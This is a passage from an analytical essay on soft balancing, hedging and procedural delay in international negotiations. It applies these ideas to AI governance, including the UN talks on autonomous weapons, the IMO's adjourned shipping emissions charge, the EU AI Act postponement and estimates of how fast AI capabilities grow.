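Brooks and Wohlforth complain that supporters of the theory treat almost any action that inconveniences the United States as soft balancing. They propose four other explanations. A state may be pursuing an economic interest, such as an arms sale. It may be dealing with a regional security problem, such as an insurgency across its border. It may think the American policy is mistaken, or its leaders may gain votes by standing up to Washington.

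Leaders' statements are a poor guide to which explanation is right. A government that wants to restrain the United States may prefer not to say so, while one that wants a better deal may talk publicly about a "multipolar world" to strengthen its bargaining position. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore ask whether a policy would materially constrain the United States, and what the governments pursuing it were willing to give up for it. They apply these questions to the four cases that supporters of the soft-balancing explanation had cited most.

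| Case | Why it looks like soft balancing | What Brooks and Wohlforth found |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's partnerships with China and India | Treaties, large arms sales and talk of multipolarity | Economic and regional motives. Russian arms makers needed exports to survive, since only 10% of them received state orders in 2001 |
| Russia's nuclear aid to Iran | Help for an opponent of the United States | Mainly economic motives. One reactor was worth up to $1 billion, and Russia tightened its terms in 2003 after evidence of Iranian weapons-related work |
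| European Union defence cooperation | Plans for a 60,000-strong force of the EU's own | Regional security. Europeans feared that America would do less in the Balkans, and their planned forces complemented American ones |
| Opposition to the Iraq war | Coordinated resistance by allies and rivals | A different mix of motives in each country, with soft balancing at most a minor one |

The Iraq case took the most work to explain because the governments opposed the war for different reasons. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was trailing before Germany's 2002 election and needed left-wing voters who opposed the war. He said he would not support an invasion even if the UN approved it, a position that a government trying to bring American power under UN control would be unlikely to take.

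Turkey's leaders had agreed to let American troops through. The motion won more votes for than against, but nineteen legislators abstained, and under Turkish rules it fell three votes short. Russia had a $12 billion oil contract and about $8 billion of Iraqi debt at stake. It let France take the lead and kept working with the United States on arms control and Afghanistan.

France is the hardest case to explain. Paul cites President Jacques Chirac's reported view of the Security Council and the European Union as counterweights to the United States, and France did want the Council to control decisions on the use of force. But it also prepared a possible contribution of 15,000 troops to the invasion. When it learned in January 2003 that the United States would go to war whatever the inspectors found, it proposed that Washington drop the second resolution, in which case France would criticise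 the war but otherwise stand aside. The public confrontation happened largely because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed the resolution for domestic reasons.

The political scientist Robert Art, quoted by Friedman and Long, offers a possible defence of the soft-balancing reading. He argues that a state bargains with the assets it has, whereas a balancing state tries to gain assets for the next dispute. By that standard, French efforts to strengthen the Security Council look like balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that states also collect assets to bargain better, without any fear of the other party. They point out that France supported the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Council had not approved, because it agreed with the policy. This is strong evidence that the French position in 2003 depended more on France's view of the war than on a settled fear of the United States.

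Brooks and Wohlforth make a convincing case that soft balancing was not the main motive in any of the four cases. Their stronger conclusion, that it played no discernible part, depends on classifying long-term bargaining and indirect threats as something else. Friedman and Long also note that a concentration of power may threaten a state's economic interests, and the state may then act both to restrain that power and to protect those interests.

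### Ordinary friction, and the reply of 2025

Lieber and Alexander (2005) object more broadly in *Waiting for Balancing*, calling soft balancing "much ado about nothing" because the concept is hard to define and the behaviour looks the same as the friction diplomacy has always had. In their view, American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, so most states had no reason to balance.

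Cold War history supports the point about friction. Brooks and Wohlforth recall that France left NATO's military command in the 1960s and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. Nobody concluded that France had become a geopolitical rival of the United States, because people could compare it with an actual rival, the Soviet Union. After 1991 that comparison was no longer available, so similar behaviour could seem more ominous.

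In their 2025 reply, Paul and colleagues reject the comparison with everyday friction. They argue that soft balancing is a concerted effort, through institutions or economic pressure, to blunt a threatening state's policies and deny them legitimacy. States must pursue it deliberately and consistently over time. A single veto, a bad-tempered summit or sanctions meant only to punish would not qualify. They add that critics wrongly refuse to call soft balancing a strategy unless it succeeds, although alliances and arms buildups often fail too.

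In their reply, Paul and colleagues also concede that the first scholars in the field defined the concept too loosely and that its boundaries remain unsettled even among supporters. Some of the studies they survey show why this matters. One treats Turkey's obstruction of cooperation between NATO and the European Union as soft balancing. It cites resentment at exclusion from European security planning, doubts about Turkey's prospects of joining the EU and the dispute over Cyprus, all of which could equally describe a policy dispute.

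The stricter definition partly answers Lieber and Alexander, since an observer can check whether states coordinated and for how long. It does much less to answer Brooks and Wohlforth. States may coordinate for years because they dislike a policy, so persistence cannot show that they feared the power behind it. Paul and colleagues say that without the concept, a sizeable share of states' balancing efforts would go unexplained. But Brooks and Wohlforth explained the main cases by other motives, and the 2025 article does not re-examine those cases to show that those explanations were wrong.

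### Three situations in AI diplomacy

Soft balancing describes weaker states acting against a power they fear, so in talks on AI the concept can apply only to resistance of that kind.

| Situation | Could it be soft balancing? | Could it be informal resistance to the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant power resists an agreement that many weaker states want | No | Yes |
| Weaker states use an agreement to restrain a dominant power | Yes | No, because they want the agreement |
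| Weaker states resist an agreement that a dominant power leads | Yes | Yes |

A dominant power that obstructs an agreement is protecting freedom it already has, as the United States did when it opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons at the CCW conference. Even if it had obstructed the rules quietly, this would not have been soft balancing, because the states that wanted them, such as Austria and Brazil, do not threaten the United States.

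China complicates this. If Washington stalled an AI agreement because it feared that China would gain control over the rules, the target would be a rival power, which the 2018 definition is broad enough to include. The political scientist Ilai Saltzman has described American policy towards Japan between the world wars as soft balancing. Friedman and Long think this stretches the concept too far, because almost any non-military response by a dominant power to a rising one would then count. On either view, the weaker states that wanted the agreement would lose it without being the target of the balancing.

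At the same conference, the states that wanted binding rules were using law and an international institution to limit what stronger states may do with their weapons, as Latin American governments had a century earlier. Their means fit the definition of soft balancing well, but their motive is uncertain. If they would want the same rules even if only weak states had autonomous weapons, they are pursuing a policy they believe in rather than balancing. Many probably would, since a cheap weapon that picks its own targets is alarming whoever has it. Their votes and proposals don't show how many were mainly concerned about American power.

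The Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance is a doubtful example of soft balancing. Its sponsors included North Korea and Belarus, which have poor relations with Washington, but the resolution can only make recommendations. Brooks and Wohlforth exclude symbolic action from soft balancing because a state trying to restrain a power must expect its measures to have some real effect.

Soft balancing and informal resistance can coincide when weaker states resist an agreement that a dominant power leads. Suppose the United States proposes an agreement requiring every country that buys advanced chips to let American inspectors see what it trains on them. Several governments privately conclude that this would give Washington lasting control over their computing. They agree to welcome the plan in public and keep requesting technical studies. If they would accept the same inspections from a Swiss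 agency, the problem is American power, but if not, they probably object to the inspections themselves or want to protect a local company.

This example only partly fits Paul's conditions. Many countries depend on American chips that they cannot replace, which discourages confrontation. But he also expects soft balancing where the dominant power cannot easily retaliate, and the United States can retaliate by refusing export licences. This gives weaker states a reason to hide their resistance. However, a state that praises an agreement in public can do little to deny it legitimacy, so it has to rely on procedure instead.

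No well-documented AI case fits this pattern. The states that quietly declined to sign at A Coruña come closest, but the United States neither led nor signed that agreement, and there is no sign that these states coordinated. They seem to have been deferring to American power or waiting to see how their relations with Washington and Beijing would develop.

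## Hedging: putting off a choice between rival powers

A government may also hold back from an agreement because it is hedging. Hedging means keeping options open between rival great powers, despite some disadvantages, because it is unclear which will come out ahead. The word comes from finance, where investors spread their money so that one bad bet does not ruin them. According to *Choosing not to choose* (Figiaconi, 2025), scholars of international relations adopted the term around 2000 to describe Southeast Asian governments that were building ties with both the United States and a rising China.

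A hedging state may think an agreement's rules are sensible and still put off adopting them if doing so would tie it to one of two rival blocs. Almost all the research on hedging concerns military and economic relations in Asia, so applying it to AI safety agreements is mostly an extrapolation.

### Rival definitions

In one of the most widely used definitions, from *Meeting the China challenge* (2005), Evelyn Goh wrote that hedging states cultivate "a middle position that forestalls or avoids having to choose one side". They do so when they cannot decide on a simpler course, such as neutrality, balancing against a power, or bandwagoning (siding with the stronger or more threatening power). The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* calls this "triangular hedging", because a gain in relations with one great power usually harms relations with the other.

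Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, compares hedging to insurance. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, he expects states to hedge when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. He counts a state as hedging only if it does three things at once: it signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties widely, and takes measures that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one question while defying it on another, so that it has something to fall back on if events turn out badly.

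Brock Tessman and Wojtek Wolfe use "strategic hedging" to describe how second-tier powers, such as China, deal with a leading state that is still dominant but in relative decline. In their account, a state hedges against this one power rather than between two. It avoids a confrontation now while preparing for one later, or for the loss of benefits that the leader provides and it relies on. Tessman and Wolfe's example is China's policy on energy security. Scholars have also used the idea to explain French opposition to the Iraq war.

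Lim and Cooper's *Reassessing Hedging* uses the narrowest definition, restricting the term to signals that leave other governments unsure how far a state shares the great powers' security interests. A state that trades with both sides and gives up nothing is not hedging under this definition, because it has not faced a choice. Many Asian states have a treaty alliance with the United States or a major territorial dispute with China, which pushes them towards balancing, so Lim and Cooper find far fewer hedgers than other scholars do.

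These definitions differ on whether allies can hedge. Kuik counts some US allies, including Thailand and Türkiye, among the states that hedge, whereas The Asan Forum's essay holds that a treaty ally of either power cannot really be said to do so. The definitions also differ on whether hedging includes seeking gains. Kuik includes both maximising gains and limiting risks. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, include only limiting risks, because nearly every government seeks gains from nearly every partner.

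Governments almost never describe their own policy as hedging. They prefer "independent", "non-aligned" or "multi-aligned". Kuik gives two reasons. Many officials consider hedging indecisive or two-faced, and a government that announced it was hedging would reveal its distrust of a great power, which would increase the risk it was trying to reduce. Observers therefore have to infer hedging from conduct, as they do with informal resistance.

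### Neighbouring strategies

Suppose power A leads an AI agreement and its rival, power B, stays out. States with different strategies would treat the agreement differently.

| Strategy | Why the state acts | Likely response to A's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Soft balancing against A | It fears A's power | Resists the agreement, preferably together with others |
| Siding with A | It expects protection or profit from A | Joins early |
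| Neutrality | It has a policy of staying out of the rivalry | Stays out for as long as the agreement belongs to one side |
| Hedging | It does not know whether A or B will prevail | Postpones joining, or joins and makes a matching arrangement with B |

The line between hedging and soft balancing depends on whether a state sees a threat or a risk. Haacke and Ciorciari use this distinction to separate hedging from balancing in general. A threat is fairly specific and comes from an identifiable actor, so a state can try to defeat it, whereas a risk is a danger that may never materialise and that a state can only manage. Paul, however, treats hedging as an umbrella strategy that includes soft balancing, diplomatic engagement and limited military balancing.

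Neutrality is harder to separate from hedging, since both involve not taking sides. Some scholars reviewed by Figiaconi regard hedging as more active, because hedgers seek deep engagement with outside powers. Others point to hedgers' fallback plans, which a neutral state may lack, or reserve "neutrality" for a status with rights and duties in international law. Figiaconi concludes that hedging is a kind of neutrality that a state adopts without declaring it, for strategic reasons, when a shift in power between the great powers seems possible. The disagreement is largely about classification, but it matters to negotiators that a hedger can easily join a bloc's agreement later, while a state with permanent neutrality written into its treaties can't.

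### The objection that every state hedges

If any mixture of cooperation and caution counts as hedging, the concept covers almost all foreign policy. Chang notes in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* that scholars have at some point described nearly every Asia-Pacific state as a hedger, including Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and the Philippines. North Korea seems to be the only exception. Other scholars say that some of the same states, such as Australia and Japan, are balancing against China. Chang criticises one typology whose six kinds of hedging together cover everything short of complete alignment or complete opposition. A definition this broad makes it impossible for any evidence to show that a state is not hedging.

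Haacke and Ciorciari report that Jones and Jenne see hedging as little more than prudent diplomacy. They also report Hemmings's suggestion that it may reflect disagreement and compromise within a government's bureaucracy, not a strategy. The Asan Forum's essay concedes that incoherent policy can send the same mixed signals as a deliberate hedge.

Defenders of the concept have mostly replied by narrowing it. Lim and Cooper require a real trade-off, which excludes much of ordinary diplomacy. Tessman and Wolfe propose a four-step procedure that filters out military balancing, normal diplomatic friction and the plain pursuit of power. Chang looks for three signs: the state assesses a danger as a risk, takes measures to reduce it, and sends ambiguous signals about its alignment. All three must appear in the same sector, whether military, political or economic. Buying Chinese goods while hosting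 American ships would not be enough, because the trade does not make the military signal ambiguous.

Kuik keeps a broad definition of hedging, but he answers the charge that the concept excludes no state. From defence white papers and related documents, he classes Malaysia and Vietnam as hedgers and Australia as a state that balances against China. However, other scholars have called Australia a hedger, so his classification does not show that two researchers would sort states the same way.

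Lim and Cooper's test is probably the most useful for AI agreements, because many AI declarations require very little. A government can endorse an American-backed text and a Chinese-backed one in the same year without giving anything up, and calling that hedging would explain nothing. Even with the stricter tests, an observer cannot distinguish a deliberate hedge from a quarrel between a trade ministry and a defence ministry without information from inside the government.

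### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why a state might wait even though it would be content with either side's rules. Blocs A and B each have their own rules for AI, and in a few years one set will prevail. A state that joins A now gains 10 if A's rules prevail and loses 10 if B's do, because it will have built its industry around the wrong standards. If it waits, it loses 3 in trade and goodwill, then gains 10 by joining the bloc whose rules prevailed.

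Let *p* be the chance that A prevails. The expected values are:

- Joining A now: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- Waiting: 10 − 3 = 7

At even odds, joining now is worth 0 and waiting is worth 7. Joining A becomes as good as waiting only when 20*p* − 10 = 7, so A's chance must be 85%. The same reasoning applies to B, so the state waits whenever A's chance is between 15% and 85%.

The result is sensitive to the terms of the choice. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

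| Change | Value of waiting | Value of joining A at even odds | A's chance at which joining equals waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 85% |
| Waiting costs 6 | 4 | 0 | 70% |
| Waiting costs 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Early joiners help write the rules and gain 16 if A prevails | 7 | 3 | about 65% |
| Members can withdraw cheaply and lose only 2 if B prevails | 7 | 4 | 75% |

If the penalty for waiting is 10, waiting is never the best choice, and the state should join whichever side is more likely to win. A chance to write the rules makes early joining more attractive, but at even odds the gain would have to reach 24 to justify joining early. If the penalty is 6 and early joiners write the rules, the state should join A once A's chance of winning reaches about 54%. An organiser who wants hedgers to join can therefore offer them a part in the drafting or an easy exit. However, with an easy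 exit, members could leave a safety agreement just when its rules began to bind.

Scholars disagree about whether a sharper rivalry leaves states less room to hedge. *When Hedging Fails*, by Korolev, points out that hedging does fail and that few studies have asked why. Chang rejects the common assumption that rising US-China tension narrows other states' options, and argues that it makes autonomy more important. Either effect is possible in the example, because great powers may punish states for refusing to choose, which increases the loss from waiting, or for joining the other side, which increases the loss from a wrong guess. If the loss from a wrong guess doubles to 20 while the loss from waiting stays at 3, the state should wait until A's chance reaches 90%. The threat of punishment can therefore prolong hedging, which fits Kuik's view in *Getting hedging right* that Washington and Beijing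 dislike hedging by small states but overlook how far their own conduct drives it.

This simplified example assumes that the winner will admit latecomers on full terms and that the state can estimate the odds. It also treats hedging as pure waiting, although most of the states in this literature are making arrangements with both sides.

### How hedgers can stall an agreement

The example also assumes that one state's decision does not affect who wins. That is reasonable for a single small state but not for a large group of them. Suppose A's agreement takes effect once twenty states ratify it, and thirty would like it to succeed. If all thirty wait for A's prospects to improve before ratifying, the agreement does not take effect, A's prospects do not improve, and the states keep waiting, even though none of them opposes the agreement.

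A state that puts off its own choice between rival powers is not informally resisting an agreement unless it also tries to delay the agreement for everyone else. It may find it awkward to be seen refusing one power's agreement, and may prefer to have nothing to sign for another year. If it asks for a postponement for that reason, it is resisting informally, even if it likes every clause.

If the United States and China both backed an agreement, a hedging state would lose its main reason to wait, because joining would no longer mean choosing between them. Their joint backing would not remove the objections of a state that disliked inspections.

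The concept of hedging is hard to apply to the missing signatures at A Coruña. Neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed the document, so signing it would not have meant joining one against the other. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation, that states were uncertain about future relations with the two powers, still resembles hedging, but it fits Goh's definition badly. It fits Kuik's better, because his hedgers insure against many risks at once, including the risk of irritating both powers.

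### South Korea, Singapore and India

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) applies the idea to AI governance by "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and ties to both the United States and China. Tran argues that modern AI is opaque because nobody, including the developers, can fully explain why a large model produces a given output, and because companies and governments keep secrets for commercial and security reasons. Regulators therefore rely on certificates, audits and documentation. Rival powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, which gives influence to third countries whose institutions both sides trust. Those countries are also unsure whose rules will prevail, so they gain from not committing too soon.

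Tran supports this with case studies of three countries, using terms from network theory to describe their positions but not measuring any networks. Tran acknowledges that the three cases are selective, that other candidates such as Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are missing, and that companies and the European Union get little attention. Tran also describes the mechanisms "irrespective of deliberate intent" and does not assume that the governments chose their strategies consciously. This is in tension with the chapter on South Korea, which presents ambiguity as a rational calculation rather than indecision. Without evidence of intention, the study can show that a country's position gave it room to manoeuvre, but not that the country was hedging on purpose.

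Tran uses South Korea as an example of delay and hedging. It is an American ally, yet more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, which threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. Seoul obtained waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they gave the companies time to rearrange multi-billion-dollar investments before committing themselves. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers, which showed how much the arrangement depended on American discretion.

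The waivers are good evidence that South Korea gained time, but they concern American export controls, not a safety agreement, and Seoul did not delay any joint text to get them. A wish to protect existing factories would explain the waivers just as well as uncertainty about which power will win. Scholars also disagree about whether South Korea still hedges. Lim and Cooper's argument about treaty allies counts against calling it a hedger, and Pacheco Pardo, Jo and colleagues find that it moved from hedging to balancing against China over the past decade. South Korea has promoted agreement on military AI as host of the Seoul summit.

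Singapore follows what Tran calls selective alignment, working with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks without aligning fully with any of them. Its strengths are data centres, undersea cables and well-regarded rules, such as the Model AI Governance Framework it introduced in 2019. Tran argues that these partnerships are easier to reverse than South Korea's investments in factories, so Singapore can commit early and in small steps. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) concludes that international conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain how they hedge. The contrast between Singapore and South Korea is consistent with that conclusion.

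The Asan Forum's essay also classes Singapore as a hedger, although by 2015 the country was hosting American warships and surveillance aircraft and leaned more towards Washington than Beijing. A hedger can therefore lean towards one power. Hedging also need not slow agreements down. If Tran is right, Singapore gains influence by making different countries' rules compatible, so it has an interest in more agreements as long as it can join several of them. Tran's evidence on Singapore and South Korea ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover how either country responded to the talks of 2026.

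According to Tran, India works by changing what governments discuss. When it hosted the 2023 G20 summit, it shifted attention from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Tran says this changed other governments' preferences, and cites the development language in later AI negotiations as evidence. But many poorer countries wanted such language anyway, so its appearance does not show that India changed anyone's mind. Changing the focus can also draw attention away from safety, whether or not the country doing it intends that.

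The United States endorsed the declaration of the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, though it had not endorsed the Paris text. That is compatible with Tran's claim that India can bridge different camps, although a text that demands little is easier for everyone to accept. India's absence from the military AI texts is harder to interpret. The United States endorsed the Seoul text and China did not, so standing aside kept India between them. Neither power endorsed the A Coruña text, and India's objection on human rights law may be a simpler explanation than hedging for its absence there.

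## Delay: how talks are slowed without being opposed

A government that opposes an agreement often only needs to delay it. No new rule applies while talks continue, so each postponement gives the government most of the benefit of a refusal without the diplomatic damage. Delay is also easy to excuse, because negotiators constantly ask for more time, usually in good faith. The talks on autonomous weapons provide the fullest record of delay in AI diplomacy. The clearest case of adjournment is in shipping, where governments have twice put off a charge on emissions.

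### How delay works at each stage

Delegates need an agenda and rules of procedure before they can discuss anything else. Under a consensus rule, one state can withhold its consent to either, perhaps because it disputes who may speak and when. The chair then has to suspend the meeting and look for a compromise in private, while the days set aside for the talks run out.

Once discussion begins, a state can slow it by asking for agreed definitions or further study first. Such requests are hard to refuse in AI because experts do disagree about terms, and they cause the longest delays when nobody has said what the study must find or by when. In 2023 China said it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous lethal weapons once states shared an understanding of the definition and conditions were "ripe" (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*).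 Even if experts settled the definition, nobody could prove that conditions were ripe.

A state can also agree that talks should continue while refusing to give delegates a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The delegates keep meeting, and every government can tell its public that talks are continuing.

Late amendments use up the time other delegations would spend consulting their capitals. If a state proposes dozens of changes on the last day, the others must either accept many of them or leave without an agreed text. Small delegations suffer most because they have fewer lawyers to read the changes.

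A motion to adjourn postpones a decision, which suits governments that are afraid to vote either yes or no. Slow ratification can also delay a treaty after it is adopted, as it has with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

### The autonomous weapons talks, 2014–2026

The parties to the CCW held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has met each year since. The group can only make recommendations. The parties set its mandate at their annual meetings and at review conferences every five years, so a state that wants to slow the work has several chances to do it.

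In November 2018, Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. None of the 88 states at the annual meeting objected to further talks, but Russia alone got the time for 2019 cut from ten days to seven, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), a press release from the main campaign for a ban. The cut was a quieter way for Russia to act on its openly stated opposition to a treaty, since it accepted the talks but left them less time.

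The December 2021 review conference sent the subject back to the experts. The United States argued that a non-binding text would do more to clarify existing law. The Swiss delegation regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block changes, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

At the annual meeting of November 2023, Russia wanted observers, who include the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, to speak only in informal sessions. At least 22 delegations, including that of the United States, defended the existing practice. Russia rejected every compromise the Argentine chair offered during a full day of argument, so the parties held the entire three-day meeting informally. They then agreed on the experts' next mandate in closed discussions, some of which ran late.

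The experts' 2023 mandate ran until the 2026 review conference, although it encouraged them to finish by the end of 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) claims that the mandate was made this long to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and 164 states had just backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons. The timing is consistent with this, but the campaign is inferring other people's motives. The group might reasonably have wanted three years, since its subject was complicated and it had ten meeting days a year.

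The experts held their last session in September 2026. By then 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the experts' report, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. Each of these delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. The group still adopted the report early the next morning, so the late revisions changed its content more than they delayed it.

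Russia returned to the question of observers on 12 and 13 November, when the parties met to review two existing protocols, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war. Russia would accept an agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole slot to stop if any party complained of a breach. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that both meetings ended without an agenda. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say.

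The same objection blocked the review conference's agenda three days later, and six hours of private consultation did not resolve the dispute that day. Russia's representative meanwhile promised "full, positive and constructive support", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

That promise, together with an objection about speaking times, looks like a clear case of informal resistance, but the evidence on intention is mixed. Russia set the same conditions at the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake. It also had a separate reason to want the EU silent, because the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. And the United States, which also opposed binding rules, argued against the Russian conditions. The quarrel with the EU was probably real, and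 the lost days probably suited Russia as well. Russia later objected directly to the substance when it refused to accept the word "negotiate".

The mandates show how far the talks have moved since 2021. The first two are in UNODA (2022) and UNODA (2025), papers from the UN's disarmament office.

| Year | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
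| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The talks have made some progress, because each new mandate has had a more definite object. But the verb the parties settled on in 2026, after a night of argument, was already in the 2021 mandate. The experts must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), so a state that opposes binding rules can raise the same objection again in 2028.

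### The shipping adjournment

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates international shipping. Its net-zero framework would set a fuel standard for large ocean-going ships and charge them for emissions above a threshold. The money would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change. In April 2025, 63 member states backed the draft, and an extraordinary session was scheduled to adopt it that October.

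The United States openly opposed the IMO's Net-Zero Framework. It threatened tariffs and port taxes, and Donald Trump attacked the "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" the day before the vote. It also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the emissions charge, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia also opposed adoption.

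Supporters began to doubt that they could win by a wide enough margin. The IMO prefers consensus, and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing afterwards. On 17 October the meeting voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The Maritime Executive says the IMO's secretariat suggested the adjournment, while HeadTopics describes a Saudi motion. Both may be right, since the secretariat could have suggested the step and Saudi Arabia then proposed it.

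Voting to adjourn let states resist the framework without openly opposing it, and many of the 57 that did so in October had not declared a position on it. At least 14 of the 63 states that had backed the draft in April did not vote against the delay. If four of the states that voted to adjourn had switched sides, the vote would have been tied.

Some of these governments presumably wanted the framework to fail and were glad not to have to say so. Others may have wanted it to succeed but gave in to pressure because they feared American tariffs, so it would be wrong to call them all resisters. The motion could attract both groups because a vote to adjourn looks the same in either case.

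At an International Maritime Organization (IMO) meeting that ended on 1 May 2026, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pushed to reopen the text of the Net-Zero Framework. Delegates chose not to force a vote. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they kept the framework as the main draft but left rival proposals under consideration. In a press statement, the US State Department claimed credit for widening the talks. The environmental group T&E accused Washington of "delay tactics", according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), but Washington was open about its role.

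Delegates at the meeting scheduled two more rounds of talks, in September and November, and planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. Observers of the September round thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. Delegates still postponed some questions to November, and five days of talks that month did not settle the main differences.

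On 30 November a revised timetable extended the regular committee meeting by one day, to 4 December, the date reserved for the adjourned session. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) concluded that this had effectively shelved the vote. The extension may have been meant only to let the committee finish its business, but it also meant that no government had to publicly back a second postponement.

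Delegates then postponed adoption until October 2027 and may replace the framework with a weaker alternative, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The one-year adjournment has become a two-year delay. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, so the earliest they could start has moved from about February 2027 to February 2029.

### Companies and the EU AI Act

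The European Union's AI Act is a law rather than an international agreement, but it shows how companies can gain from postponed AI rules. Its strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules on high-risk AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first and that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026. ITPro's *'This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market'* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (a delay of 16 months)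 and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Parliament adopted the change in June.

The Commission formally requested the postponement, but it had heard a good deal from industry. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington had raised concerns about innovation and AI training. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The count measures access and cannot show what anyone asked for. Neither TRT World nor Soares names a company that requested this postponement.

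The Commission's reason is plausible, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. Outsiders can also check this reason. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the same firms ask for more time, there will be a much stronger case that the delay is a form of resistance.

The 16-month delay can also permanently exempt some products, which its official reason does not require. Under Article 111 of the Act, a system that reaches the market before the duties apply does not have to meet them unless the company later modifies it significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a company launches it before December 2027. Companies therefore have a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. Legislators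 could have moved the dates without this effect by requiring older systems to comply after a grace period.

Critics who think the Act is too strict are also unhappy with the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law overregulates and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, since Brussels has only given itself more time.

### What a year costs in AI

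Delay does lasting damage if the thing to be regulated changes or spreads in the meantime. A large ship lasts about 25 years, so one built during a two-year postponement to burn oil may go on burning it into the 2050s. In AI, the technology itself changes quickly.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026 have such measures doubling about every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter version, which requires an 80% success rate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

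If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year adjournment. Models that could complete one-hour tasks when the talks stopped could complete eight-hour tasks when the talks resumed. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put at 89 days for the period since 2024, but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

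| Doubling time | Growth over a one-year delay | Growth over a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | about 295 times |

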